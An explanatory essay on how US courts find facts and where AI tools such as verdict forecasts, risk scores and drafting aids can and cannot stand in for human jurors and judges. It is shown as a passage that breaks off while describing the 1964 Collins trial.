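# Human fact-finding and the limits of AI in courts, juries and judicial decisions

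## How courts find facts and where AI can enter

Fact-finding is the part of a court case in which someone decides what happened. A court cannot rule on whether a driver must pay damages, or whether a prisoner should go free, until someone has decided whether the light was red or who held the knife. Most legal systems give this job to people, who may be jurors from the general public, a professional judge, or a panel of both. The person or group that decides the facts is called the fact-finder, and a decision that something did or did not happen is called a finding of fact.

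Companies and researchers have built AI systems that forecast how a court will rule, imitate jurors, draft awards for arbitrators (private judges whom the parties to a dispute agree to use), or score the risk that a defendant will commit a new offence. Lawyers, judges and legislators disagree about whether the output of these systems may inform a human finding, replace part of it, or replace all of it. The answer depends on what a human finding is and who has authority to make it, which are both easiest to see in an ordinary trial.

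### One robbery, from charge to appeal

Suppose a man in a grey hood walks into a corner shop in an American city at 9:40 one evening, keeps one hand in his jacket pocket, tells the clerk he has a gun and leaves with $640. Three days later the police arrest Daniel Reed, who lives nearby. The prosecutor charges him with robbery, which roughly means taking property from a person by force or the threat of force. Most American defendants plead guilty at this point, so no jury hears their case. Reed says he was at his sister's flat at the time, and he goes to trial.

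Before the jurors hear any evidence, the judge decides whether it is admissible, meaning whether they may hear it. Reed's lawyer objects to the clerk's identification because the police showed her a single photograph of Reed instead of a row of similar faces, which may have led her to identify him. The lawyer also objects to the prosecutor's plan to mention Reed's theft conviction from six years ago. The judge admits the identification but excludes the conviction, because jurors might punish Reed for his past.

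The clerk testifies that Reed is the robber. Reed's sister testifies that he was with her. A detective plays a blurred security video. The jurors must decide whom to believe (credibility) and whether the prosecutor has proved each element of robbery. The judge tells them what robbery means in law and how sure they must be to convict, but they decide whether Reed did it. They deliberate in private and give a verdict without reasons. If they acquit, the case ends, because an American prosecutor cannot appeal an acquittal, even one that plainly contradicts the evidence.

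In this case, the jurors convict Reed. In most states the judge then chooses the sentence within statutory limits and may consider information the jurors never saw, such as Reed's old conviction, his work record, and perhaps a risk score, which is a statistical estimate of how likely he is to offend again. But if state law raises the maximum sentence for a robber who actually carried a gun, the jury must decide whether Reed carried one.

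Reed appeals. Three judges read the transcript and hear the lawyers' arguments, but no witness testifies, and Reed cannot simply ask the judges to believe his sister. He can argue that the trial judge made a legal error, such as admitting the identification. He can also argue that no rational jury could have convicted on this evidence, but that argument is hard to win because the appeal judges must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the verdict.

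### Facts, law and the ground between

Whether the man in the hood was Daniel Reed is a question of fact. A question of law, such as whether a pretended gun can count as a threat of force, should have the same answer for every defendant in the state. Everyone may agree on what the man said and did, and on the legal definition, but still dispute whether his conduct meets that definition. American lawyers call this a mixed question of law and fact. According to *Not Shaken Not Stirred* (2026), an article in *Judicature*, the phrase occurs in more than 10,000 court opinions and has three possible meanings, though federal courts usually use it to mean only the application of the law to the facts.

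How a question is classified determines how closely an appeal court reviews the answer. Appeal judges decide questions of law afresh, but they review findings of fact "with a serious thumb on the scale" for the court that heard the evidence, as the U.S. Supreme Court put it (quoted in Alston & Bird, 2018). They may review a mixed question either way, depending on whether answering it is mostly legal or mostly factual work. In *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018), the Supreme Court deferred to a bankruptcy judge's conclusion that a transaction was at arm's length, meaning on the terms strangers would make. The distinction also matters for AI, because a judge who asks a system whether the agreed facts amount to a threat is asking it to apply the law to those facts, which goes beyond legal research.

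### How sure the fact-finder must be

Judges and jurors did not see the events they rule on, so the law uses a standard of proof to set how much doubt is tolerable. In most civil cases, such as a claim for unpaid rent, the claimant must show that their account is more likely true than not, which American courts call a preponderance of the evidence. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A less common standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, falls between the two, and some courts use it for allegations of fraud.

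In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital, the U.S. Supreme Court explained these standards as a way to allocate the risk of error. Parties to a private money dispute share that risk about equally, but in a criminal trial society bears almost all of it. If the evidence in each of a hundred separate disputes makes the accusation 60 per cent likely to be true, courts applying the civil standard would find against all hundred of the accused, including about forty who did nothing wrong. Courts applying the criminal standard would acquit all hundred, and about sixty of them would be guilty.

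Nine years earlier, in *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court had explained why it accepted that tradeoff. It argued that criminal law loses its moral force if people are left wondering whether the state condemns the innocent, and that everyone should be confident that the government cannot obtain a conviction without convincing "a proper factfinder". In *Addington*, the justices conceded that they knew of no studies directly relevant to how well jurors understand the different standards.

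*Addington* also separates two kinds of question that are easy to confuse when a machine produces a number. In a criminal trial, the question is whether the accused did the act, while in a commitment hearing it is whether a person is ill and dangerous. The second depends on how experts interpret the facts, and the Court doubted that a state could ever prove illness and dangerousness beyond reasonable doubt. A risk score estimates future conduct, so it has no bearing on whether Reed robbed the shop.

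### Why appeal courts defer

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985) gives the fullest explanation of why appeal courts defer to trial judges' findings of fact. In 1975 Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, was the only woman among eight applicants to run the small city's recreation programmes. A committee of four men and one woman chose a 24-year-old man. After a two-day trial without a jury, a federal judge found that the committee had rejected Anderson because of her sex. An appeal court read the same record, thought the man better qualified, and reversed the decision. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's finding. It held that an appeal court may overturn a finding only if, after considering all the evidence, it has a "definite and firm conviction" that the trial judge made a mistake. If the evidence permits two views, the fact-finder's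 choice stands.

Part of the dispute was about a remark by Auddie Boone, the woman on the committee. She testified that only Anderson had faced questions about what her spouse would think, but then recalled telling the successful candidate, who had just married, that his new bride wouldn't mind. The trial judge took this as a joke, while the appeal judges took it as proof that the man had faced the same question. The Supreme Court observed that nobody could tell from the paper record who was right, but Boone's tone of voice might have settled it in the courtroom.

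Appeals courts defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, and the best-known reason is that the trial judge observed the witnesses' tone and demeanour. The U.S. Supreme Court gave other reasons that apply even without live witnesses. It reasoned that trial judges become good at finding facts because they do it constantly, and that fully reweighing the evidence on appeal would use a lot of court resources and add little accuracy. It added that the parties have already put their effort into persuading one judge and should not have to persuade three more. The majority therefore extended deference even to findings based only on documents. Justice Blackmun declined to join that step because the case did not require it.

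Only some of these reasons for deference apply to a machine. A system that works from a transcript is no better placed than an appeal judge to assess Mrs Boone's tone of voice, so tone of voice is no reason to defer to its output. Cost and finality would still be reasons to defer to the first decision, whether a person or a machine made it.

### Trials without a jury

Anderson's trial was what Americans call a bench trial, in which one judge both rules on the law and finds the facts. A judge who excludes evidence in such a trial has usually already seen it and must try to disregard it. The result is easier to check than a jury's, however, because a jury normally gives only a verdict, while a federal judge who tries a civil case alone must state findings and legal conclusions in writing or aloud on the court record.

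Courts in the civil-law tradition, a family of legal systems found in continental Europe and much of Latin America and Asia, go further in this direction. Professional judges, in some courts together with lay members, usually decide guilt and sentence in the same deliberation. The presiding judge typically leads the questioning and works from a written file compiled by investigators. In France's assize courts, which try very serious crimes, three judges and six jurors deliberate together and must decide whether they have an *intime conviction*, a deep personal conviction, of guilt. Many of these systems also allow the facts to be heard again on a first appeal, so the trial court's findings have less protection than Reed's verdict. A rule about AI and juries written for Ohio will therefore need changes before it can apply in Lyon.

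### Five roles for AI

AI output could enter Reed's case in at least five ways: as evidence, advice to the judge, a forecast, a draft, or the decision itself.

AI output offered as evidence goes before the fact-finder like any other exhibit. The prosecutor might offer the result of software that compares the face in the security video with Reed's. The judge decides whether the jury may hear it, the defence can challenge it, and the jurors decide how much weight to give it.

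AI can enter a case as advice to the judge. The standard example is a risk score at sentencing, which raised a question of due process (the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes life, liberty or property) in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. Simpler uses are now more common. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes asks an AI tool for questions to put to the lawyers. He also has it produce a timeline of the case from court filings, which involves choices about which events matter.

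A forecast is an estimate, made beforehand, of how the court or jury will decide. Reed's lawyer might want one before advising him on a plea offer. If the forecast gives an 85 per cent chance of conviction, that is an estimate of the likely verdict, whereas a finding is a conclusion about what happened. A forecast can be accurate even if the verdict is mistaken. If local juries tend to convict men who look like Reed whatever the evidence, an excellent forecasting system will accurately predict wrongful convictions. The distinction also matters constitutionally, since the Supreme Court held in *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993) that judges may not supply a guilty verdict that a jury never reached.

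In principle, drafting begins after somebody has decided the case. Rodriguez told Wu that in areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI write the ruling once he has settled on the judgment. Judges have long accepted drafts written by other people. In Anderson's case, the trial judge announced the result, asked her lawyers to write detailed findings, took objections from the city and then issued his own version. The U.S. Supreme Court criticised judges who copy a winning party's findings word for word, but held that even copied findings are the court's own. It is an open question whether the same rule should apply to text written by AI, which can introduce errors into a ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) recounts how Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, blamed an intern's use of generative AI for a flawed opinion and banned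 the technology from his chambers.

In the last role, AI makes the decision itself, and its output takes effect as the verdict or judgment. Sabra's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems*, a Stimson Center case study of courts in Asia, Africa and Latin America, found no fully autonomous system issuing final decisions in those courts, but it did find borderline cases. Brazil's Supreme Court uses a system called Victor to identify appeals that meet the public-interest test for a hearing, and Sabra says this screening arguably decides which cases the court hears. Whether a system has this role depends largely on human review, meaning that a person examines the output, and can change it, before it takes effect. If a judge signs an AI draft without reading it, the system has made the decision, however the court's rules classify it.

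Many of the newer tools are language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Given a question and perhaps a case file, the program builds an answer by repeatedly adding a likely next piece. Further training makes the answers more useful and more often correct, but the same process that can produce a sound summary of the clerk's testimony can also produce a plausible citation to a case that does not exist.

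### How many judges use it

UNESCO's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* (2024) presented the results of a survey of more than 500 "judicial operators" in 96 countries, which Fortune (2024) dates to 2023. Of those surveyed, 44 per cent had used AI tools for their work, and only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. Sabra reports that the most common uses were searching for information (43 per cent) and drafting documents (28 per cent). "Judicial operators" is a wider group than judges, so the 44 per cent is not the share of judges who had used AI.

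*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey sent in December 2025 to 502 American federal judges, randomly sampled from 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges. Of the 112 who replied, just over 60 per cent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30 per cent, while 15.5 per cent used AI for document review. One judge reported that a law clerk, out of curiosity, had asked an AI system for a memo on a question she had already researched, and that ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake.

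The figures need some care. Fewer than a quarter of the sample answered, and judges with strong views on AI, for or against, may have been more likely to respond. Only six appeal judges took part. Fifteen respondents said both that they used a listed tool and that they did not use AI in their work at all. Rodriguez, the enthusiast from Texas, is also a co-author. Still, Jaitley and colleagues asked about the uses that matter most here. Of the 110 judges who answered that question, five (4.5 per cent) said they used AI to "inform decisions". Two said they used it to "make decisions", an option the questionnaire did not define.

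## Sullivan v. Louisiana and why a predicted verdict is not a verdict

American judges were deciding how far a predicted verdict can replace a real one long before anyone wrote software to predict verdicts. The question comes up when something goes wrong at a trial but the appeal judges feel sure that a jury would have convicted anyway. In the leading case, *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously held that such certainty could not justify upholding a murder conviction.

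### A murder verdict under the wrong definition of doubt

Louisiana prosecutors charged Sullivan with committing first-degree murder during an armed robbery at a New Orleans bar. Michael Hillhouse, a convicted felon and Sullivan's alleged accomplice, testified under a grant of immunity and named Sullivan as the murderer. Several other people had been in the bar, but only one testified. She had failed to identify either man at a line-up, but she told the jury that both men committed the robbery and that she saw Sullivan hold a gun to the victim's head. Sullivan's lawyer argued that there was reasonable doubt about the killer's identity and intent.

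The trial judge then defined reasonable doubt for the jurors in essentially the same words that the Supreme Court had held unconstitutional in *Cage v. Louisiana* (1990). The *Cage* definition equated a reasonable doubt with "grave uncertainty" and "actual substantial doubt", so a juror might have thought that a smaller but still reasonable doubt did not count. The jury convicted Sullivan and recommended a death sentence. Louisiana's highest court ordered a new sentencing hearing because his lawyer had been ineffective at the first one, but it upheld the conviction because it was satisfied beyond a reasonable doubt that the faulty definition had made no difference.

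### Why the error could not be harmless

Under *Chapman v. California* (1967), American appeal courts do not reverse a conviction for most constitutional errors if the prosecution shows, beyond a reasonable doubt, that the error did not contribute to the verdict. Lawyers call such an error harmless. A few errors, such as trial before a biased judge or total denial of a lawyer, always invalidate the conviction. Lawyers call these errors structural.

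Due process requires the prosecution to prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, and the Sixth Amendment requires that a jury decide whether it has. Justice Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, reasoned that neither right means much without the other. Jurors could not find a defendant "probably guilty" and then leave the judge to decide whether the proof went beyond a reasonable doubt. For a conviction, the Constitution therefore requires a jury's verdict of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and Sullivan's jurors had never given one because they had used the wrong definition of reasonable doubt.

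Without such a verdict, an appeal court had nothing to review for harmless error. Under the *Chapman* test, the court considers whether the error affected the verdict that the jury in the case actually gave. The most it could say about Sullivan was that a properly instructed jury would surely have convicted him. Scalia wrote that "to hypothesize a guilty verdict that was never in fact rendered" would violate the right to a jury, however inescapable the findings behind it. Otherwise, he argued, a trial judge could order a conviction whenever the evidence was overwhelming, and an appeal court could uphold the order. American law has long barred judges from directing a conviction, however strong the evidence, though they may direct an acquittal if the prosecution's evidence is legally insufficient.

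Chief Justice Rehnquist joined the opinion with what he called "lingering doubts". He pointed out that jurors normally announce only "guilty" or "not guilty", so appeal judges who ask whether an error mattered always speculate to some degree about what happened in the jury room. He agreed with the result because a defective definition of reasonable doubt affects every finding the jurors make. His doubts matter because six years later he wrote the majority opinion that narrowed *Sullivan*.

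### What a near-perfect forecast would change

Suppose a company builds a system that forecasts American jury verdicts extremely well. It gives a 99 per cent chance that a jury will convict Daniel Reed, who is accused of the corner-shop robbery. If the system is well calibrated, real juries would acquit about ten of every thousand defendants with the same forecast. The forecast does not identify those ten, so a court that entered convictions based on it would convict them too.

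A better system would shrink that number, but it would not solve the legal problem under *Sullivan*. Scalia accepted for the sake of argument that a jury would surely have convicted, and held that this was "not enough". His objection did not depend on whether Louisiana's judges had correctly predicted what a jury would do, so a more accurate forecast would not answer it.

There is also a practical difficulty, because forecasting systems learn from past verdicts. If forecasts replaced juries in some class of cases, there would be no new verdicts in that class to check them against, and nobody could tell whether the system still matched what jurors in the community would decide.

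People can still act on forecasts outside the courtroom. A prosecutor may drop a case that looks unwinnable, and Reed may accept a plea offer because his lawyer's software predicts a conviction. His conviction would then rest on his guilty plea and his waiver of the right to trial. Most American defendants plead guilty, so an accurate forecast could affect far more cases through plea decisions than by replacing juries, and *Sullivan* has little bearing on those decisions.

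### Neder and the element the jury never considered

The U.S. Supreme Court came much closer to accepting a predicted finding in *Neder v. United States* (1999). Ellis Neder, a Florida lawyer and property developer, kept more than $7 million from loans he had obtained against inflated land values, and he left nearly all of it off his tax returns. One element of the tax crime was that his false statements were material, meaning capable of influencing the tax authorities' decision. The trial judge told the jurors that they need not consider materiality and decided it himself. Under a later Supreme Court ruling, this violated Neder's right to a jury.

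Five justices held that the violation could be harmless and was harmless here. Neder had failed to report about $5 million of income. He never disputed that such a sum was material, and argued instead that the money was a loan he meant to repay and that he had relied on professional advice. Rehnquist wrote that an appeals court should ask whether it is clear beyond a reasonable doubt that a rational jury would have convicted without the error. He conceded that it would not be illogical to extend *Sullivan* to a missing element. But the Court had excused similar errors in earlier cases, and a new trial would have focused on the issues that the first jury had properly decided.

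Scalia dissented, joined by Justices Souter and Ginsburg. He distinguished speculation that confirms a decision from speculation that replaces one, using the example of ordering at a restaurant. If he orders for his wife, the choice is not hers, even if he is certain what she would have picked. If she orders and leaves the table, and he tells the waiter to keep her order despite a change in the side dish, the order is still hers, even if he has misjudged what she would want. He doubted that "a low-error rate would persuade my wife" to let him make a habit of ordering for her. The example applies almost unchanged to verdict forecasts, whose sellers' main claim is a low error rate.

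Scalia also asked how many elements a judge may take from the jury. The majority agreed that a judge cannot take all of them, but held that taking one can be forgiven. Scalia could find no principle for deciding where, between one and all, the error stops being forgivable. The majority replied, in effect, that constitutional law need not follow every principle to its limit.

Justice Stevens tried to avoid the problem by arguing that the jurors had necessarily found materiality when they found that Neder had misreported his total income, because total income obviously matters to a tax bill. Scalia answered that a jury has the right to apply "its own logic (or illogic)", so a judge cannot treat a conclusion as the jury's merely because it follows from something the jury found. His answer counts against any attempt to complete a verdict by inference, whether by a judge or a computer.

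The majority limited its ruling by saying that an appeal court should not call the error harmless if the defendant contested the missing element and raised evidence that could support a finding in his favour. Rehnquist insisted that judges who apply this test do not become a second jury, because they ask only whether the record contains evidence that could rationally lead to a different finding. Critics disagreed, and Carter (2001) called the decision a "debacle" in the subtitle of *The Sporting Approach to Harmless Error*. Even if *Neder* is right, it helps a forecaster less than it first appears to, because a prediction that jurors would convict does not show that the record lacks evidence on which they could rationally have acquitted.

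### What a rational jury could do

Judges also refer to imaginary juries when a convicted defendant argues that the evidence was too weak. The test comes from *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979). Jackson admitted shooting Mary Houston Cole, an employee of the local jail who had befriended him while he was held there. He claimed self-defence or, alternatively, that he had been too drunk to plan a killing. A judge sitting without a jury convicted him of first-degree murder. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, noting among other things that Jackson had reloaded his revolver before the fatal shots, shot Cole twice at close range and then driven without mishap to North Carolina.

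Appeal judges applying *Jackson*, as they would on Reed's appeal, read the evidence in the prosecution's favour and ask whether "any rational trier of fact" could have found every element beyond a reasonable doubt. They do not ask whether they would convict or how the fact-finder actually reasoned.

Whether evidence is sufficient to convict is a different question from how likely a jury is to convict. Suppose a system correctly predicts that only one jury in twenty would convict on certain evidence. That one jury might still be rational, in which case the evidence is sufficient. A forecast of near-certain conviction would not show that the evidence was sufficient, because a prejudiced jury can be easy to predict. The justices observed that a properly instructed jury may occasionally convict even when no rational fact-finder could.

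The test also works in only one direction, since it can free a defendant after a conviction but cannot convict anyone. It seldom frees anyone, at least on the figures Justice Stevens gave in a separate opinion. Of 127 federal convictions that appeal courts had reviewed in a recent volume of reported cases, he found three that they had overturned for insufficient evidence.

### Summary judgment and Suja Thomas's objection

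In civil cases judges go further and sometimes end the dispute before any jury sits, by granting summary judgment. The governing test comes from the Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby, Inc.* (1986), a libel case unrelated to the schoolteacher Phyllis Anderson. Liberty Lobby, a self-described "citizens' lobby", and its founder Willis Carto sued over magazine articles that portrayed them as neo-Nazi and racist. Because they were public figures, they had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the publishers knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were.

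The justices held that a judge asked for summary judgment must decide whether a reasonable jury could find for the other side under the standard of proof that would apply at trial. If not, no trial is needed. The judge should not weigh the evidence or decide who is telling the truth, and at this stage must believe the other side's evidence. In *Tolan v. Cotton* (2014), a suit over a police officer's use of force, the Supreme Court set aside a ruling for the officer because the appeals court had not believed his opponent's evidence.

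In *Why Summary Judgment Is Unconstitutional* (2007), the legal scholar Suja Thomas argued that the Seventh Amendment preserves the civil jury as it existed under English common law in 1791, and that no procedure of that time allowed a judge to end a case by deciding what a reasonable jury could find. English judges could end a case without a verdict only if one party accepted the truth of the other's evidence and the inferences to be drawn from it. American courts have not adopted her view, and the Supreme Court has treated summary judgment as constitutional for over a century, usually on the ground that a jury has no role where there is no real dispute of fact.

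She nonetheless identifies a weakness, because judges have no direct way to know what a reasonable jury could conclude. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, point out that judges often rely on their own intuition about how ordinary people understand evidence. They suggest that language models trained on the responses of human mock jurors might one day help. The commercial models they tested imitated jurors poorly, and the researchers warn that courts relying on inaccurate simulations could base legal doctrine on caricatures of human reasoning.

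Even an accurate simulation would leave the legal question open. Suppose a hundred simulated juries heard Liberty Lobby's evidence and eight found for it. A judge would still have to decide whether those eight had been reasonable, and *Liberty Lobby* sets no percentage of juries that would settle the matter. The result might make a judge more cautious about ruling that no reasonable jury could find for Liberty Lobby. But it would be a poor reason to end the case, because a verdict that few juries reach can still be reasonable.

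### How firm the line is

In criminal cases, judges may consider what a hypothetical jury would do when protecting a defendant from weak evidence, or when deciding whether an error affected a real jury's verdict. They may not use that prediction to convict a defendant when no jury reached a verdict. *Neder* fits neither category neatly, because the jury convicted without considering one element of the offense.

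The ban on directed convictions looks secure. No justice in *Sullivan* or *Neder* questioned it, and the *Neder* majority denied that its ruling put the ban at risk. Whether a judge may decide a single element is much less settled, and the Supreme Court still applies a stricter rule at trial than on appeal. In *Erlinger v. United States* (2024), it held that a jury must decide whether a defendant committed his earlier crimes on different occasions, if the answer exposes him to a longer sentence. The answer will often be obvious, but the majority said that this was no reason to give the decision to a judge. Chief Justice Roberts agreed, and added in a separate opinion that violations of this right are subject to harmless-error review. A trial judge must therefore leave even an obvious question to the jury, but an appeal court may let the sentence stand if the judge's failure to do so was harmless.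 If prosecutors ever offer verdict forecasts to American appeal courts, they will most likely use them to argue that an error was harmless.

### Why it matters who decides

Who reaches a verdict matters even when everyone can foresee the result, because the jury exists partly to protect the accused from the government. Article III of the Constitution requires that the trial of all crimes except impeachment be by jury, and the Sixth Amendment promises the accused "a speedy and public trial, by an impartial jury". In *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968) the Supreme Court extended the right to serious criminal cases in state courts. A judge had sentenced Gary Duncan, a Black teenager, to 60 days in jail for allegedly slapping a white boy on the elbow, after Louisiana refused him a jury. The Court described the jury as a safeguard "against the corrupt or overzealous prosecutor and against the compliant,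 biased, or eccentric judge".

Accuracy is only part of the jury's purpose. Scalia argued in *Neder* that judges are officers of the government, and that the people who wrote the Constitution did not trust them to decide criminal guilt. On this view, an appeal court that declares a defendant obviously guilty misunderstands the jury's role, because the jury exists partly to guard against judges who become too confident or too obedient. The argument applies at least as strongly to a forecasting system that the state buys, configures and can replace.

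Since 2000 the Supreme Court has also extended the jury's role into sentencing. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), it held that any fact that raises the maximum sentence, other than an earlier conviction, must be proved to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. *Blakely v. Washington* (2004) strengthened the rule. Ralph Blakely had pleaded guilty to kidnapping his estranged wife, and on the facts he admitted, his sentence could not exceed 53 months. The judge found that he had acted with deliberate cruelty and sentenced him to 90 months. The Court held that the extra time was unlawful because no jury had found the cruelty and Blakely had not admitted it.

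The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in federal civil "suits at common law" worth more than twenty dollars, and restricts how courts may re-examine the facts that a jury has found. It does not bind state courts, though most state constitutions contain a similar right. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court applied it to a penalty imposed by a federal agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, had tried the fund manager George Jarkesy for fraud before one of its own administrative judges and imposed a $300,000 civil penalty. The Court held that he was entitled to a jury in a federal court, because the claim closely resembled an old common-law action for fraud. It left room for agencies to decide other matters, such as immigration cases and claims to public benefits. *Jarkesy* would be an obstacle for a federal agency that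 wanted an AI system to impose fraud penalties, even if the use of AI raised no legal problem of its own.

### The power to acquit against the evidence

Jurors can also acquit a defendant when the evidence and the law call for a conviction, which is called jury nullification. They might think the law unjust or the punishment far too harsh. In *Sparf v. United States* (1895), the Supreme Court held that jurors must take the law from the judge and have no right to decide it for themselves. Judges therefore generally refuse to tell jurors that they can nullify. Jurors still have the power to do so, because an acquittal is final and needs no reasons. In *Jackson*, the Supreme Court acknowledged that a fact-finder may enter an "unassailable but unreasonable" verdict of not guilty, but said that this power to err on the side of mercy does not include a power to convict unreasonably.

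A forecast could account for nullification statistically. If juries in one county often acquit people charged with possessing small amounts of cannabis, a good system will pick up the pattern. But predicting that jurors would show mercy is not the same as showing it. The forecast also tends to lag behind public opinion because the system learns from cases that earlier juries decided, so it is likely to miss the first jurors who refuse to convict under an unpopular law.

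The history of nullification gives only mixed support to human juries, however. In the American South, all-white juries repeatedly acquitted white men who had killed Black people, including the two men who later admitted to murdering 14-year-old Emmett Till in 1955. The finality of an acquittal protects defendants from an oppressive state, but it can also deprive victims of the state's protection. Someone who regards nullification mainly as lawlessness will see a machine's inability to nullify as an advantage.

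Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, defends human jurors without relying on nullification. She argues that jurors ought to feel the burden of possibly inflicting pain on an innocent person, and that a software tool can measure how uncertain it is without having to determine what kind of uncertainty that is. An uneasy juror must decide whether to discuss the case further or accept that the evidence falls short. Chakravarti draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces reasonable doubt to medieval Christians' fear of passing judgment on others. In Whitman's account, the law's unanimity requirement lets twelve people share the moral weight of a conviction.

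Chakravarti's argument is about legitimacy, and she offers no evidence that modern jurors deliberate as conscientiously as she describes. It does fit the criminal standard of proof. The justices wrote in *Jackson* that this standard is meant to bring the fact-finder to "a subjective state of near certitude". An AI system can output a high probability, but whether it can reach such a state is doubtful at best. The argument is weaker in a dispute over an unpaid invoice, where nobody faces punishment.

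### Whether jurors must be human

None of these decisions involved a machine, so we can only infer what they imply for an AI juror. The Constitution does not define "jury" or say that jurors must be human, presumably because nobody in 1789 imagined anything else. A federal statute currently bars AI jurors from federal courts because it requires jurors to be American citizens, and no AI system is a citizen. But Congress could amend the statute, and the states write their own rules, so the harder question is what the Constitution would allow.

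The best argument for flexibility is that the Supreme Court has already departed from tradition. English and American juries had twelve members for centuries, but in *Williams v. Florida* (1970) the Court allowed six. It treated the number as a historical accident and asked what juries are for. Someone could argue that human membership is also an accident, if a machine performs the function equally well. However, the *Williams* majority found the essential feature of a jury in "the commonsense judgment of a group of laymen" and in the community's participation and shared responsibility, all of which depend on people.

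*Ballew v. Georgia* (1978) showed that jury size has a lower limit. A five-person Georgia jury had convicted the manager of an Atlanta cinema for showing an obscene film, and the Court reversed the conviction. Justice Blackmun relied on studies suggesting that smaller groups deliberate less effectively and are less likely to include members of minorities. His opinion is relevant to AI because it shows that justices will consider empirical research about how juries perform. It would not support a panel of twelve copies of one language model, because the copies share the same training, and any differences the operator introduces between them are not like those among twelve people with separate lives.

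The fair cross-section rule is a further obstacle. In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state must draw its jurors from a representative cross-section of the community, and struck down a system that left women out unless they volunteered in writing. A particular jury need not mirror the population, but the state may not systematically exclude a distinctive group from the pool. An all-AI jury would exclude everyone, even if the system had learned from people of every background. The rule protects citizens' chance to serve as well as the range of opinions in the jury room.

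A defendant can give up the right to a jury. In federal criminal cases the waiver must be in writing, and both the prosecution and the judge must agree to it. In *Singer v. United States* (1965) the Supreme Court upheld the requirement that the prosecution consent, reasoning that a defendant who is refused a trial by judge alone still gets the jury trial that the Constitution promises. Waiver replaces one authorised fact-finder with another, so these rules don't let Reed choose a machine, even if he thinks it would treat him more fairly. Parties to a civil dispute have far more freedom, because they can agree to take it out of court and into private arbitration.

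### The same question about federal judges

When Reed waives a jury, a judge finds the facts, which raises a similar question about whether the judge must be a person. Article III of the Constitution gives the judicial power of the United States to judges who "hold their Offices during good Behaviour", which in practice means for life, and whose pay cannot be reduced while they serve. The drafters included these protections so that judges could rule against the government without fear for their jobs or income. Neither protection would matter for software, and whoever controls its updates could change its decisions without removing it from office.

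The Supreme Court's short 2019 decision in *Yovino v. Rizo* suggests how strictly it reads these provisions. Judge Stephen Reinhardt of the federal appeal court in California had written an opinion and cast his vote in an equal-pay case, but he died 11 days before the court issued its decision. His colleagues counted his vote anyway, since he had completed his work and nobody doubted what he thought. The justices set the ruling aside, reasoning that a judge may change his mind until the decision is released and that a dead judge can no longer exercise judicial power. It is hard to see how a court that may not count a dead judge's known and recorded view could count a program's estimate of what a living judge would decide.

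Article III lets judges take a good deal of help. In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), a magistrate judge, who lacks life tenure, heard the witnesses in a dispute about a confession and recommended a ruling. A district judge adopted the recommendation without hearing the witnesses again. The Supreme Court approved because the district judge had made the final decision and could have recalled the witnesses. A judge who uses AI advice might rely on the same reasoning, though the magistrate judge, unlike an AI, was a sworn officer who saw the witnesses in person. Much would depend on whether the judge had really made the decision, which is hard for anyone outside chambers to establish.

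Consent does not remove every limit here either. In *Wellness International Network v. Sharif* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed bankruptcy judges, who also lack life tenure, to decide certain claims if the parties knowingly agree. The Court stressed that Article III judges appoint bankruptcy judges and supervise their work. However, state courts hear most American cases. Article III does not apply to them, and many of their judges are elected for fixed terms. A state that wanted to try an AI judge in small claims would have to satisfy its own constitution and the federal guarantee of due process.

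## People v. Collins, Rule 707 and the proof of facts by probability

The judges in *Sullivan v. Louisiana* and *Neder* argued about predictions of what a jury would decide. A lawyer can also offer the jury, as evidence, a probability that the disputed event itself happened. A Los Angeles prosecutor did this in 1964, when he invited jurors to infer a one in 12 million chance that the couple on trial for a robbery were innocent. In *People v. Collins* (1968), the California Supreme Court reversed the husband's conviction and explained why the number was wrong.

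### One chance in 12 million

Juanita Brooks was walking home along an alley when someone pushed her to the ground and took her purse, which held between $35 and $40. She saw a young woman with blondish hair running away. John Bass, who was watering his lawn at the end of the alley, saw a white woman with a dark blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. The police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, an interracial couple who drove a yellow Lincoln with a white top. Brooks could not identify Janet and had not seen the driver. Bass identified Malcolm as the driver at the trial, but he had been unsure at an earlier police line-up, when Malcolm had no beard.

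To strengthen this evidence, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor from a state college. The instructor explained the product rule, by which the probabilities of independent events are multiplied to get the probability that all of them happen. For example, the chance of rolling a two with one die is 1/6, so the chance of rolling two in a row is 1/36. The prosecutor then supplied figures of his own: 1/10 for a partly yellow car, 1/4 for a man with a moustache, 1/10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1/3 for a woman with blonde hair, 1/10 for a Black man with a beard, and 1/1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. Their product is 1 in 12 million. He told the jury that these were conservative estimates and that the real figure was "something like one in a billion". The jury convicted both defendants after five ballots, and only Malcolm appealed.

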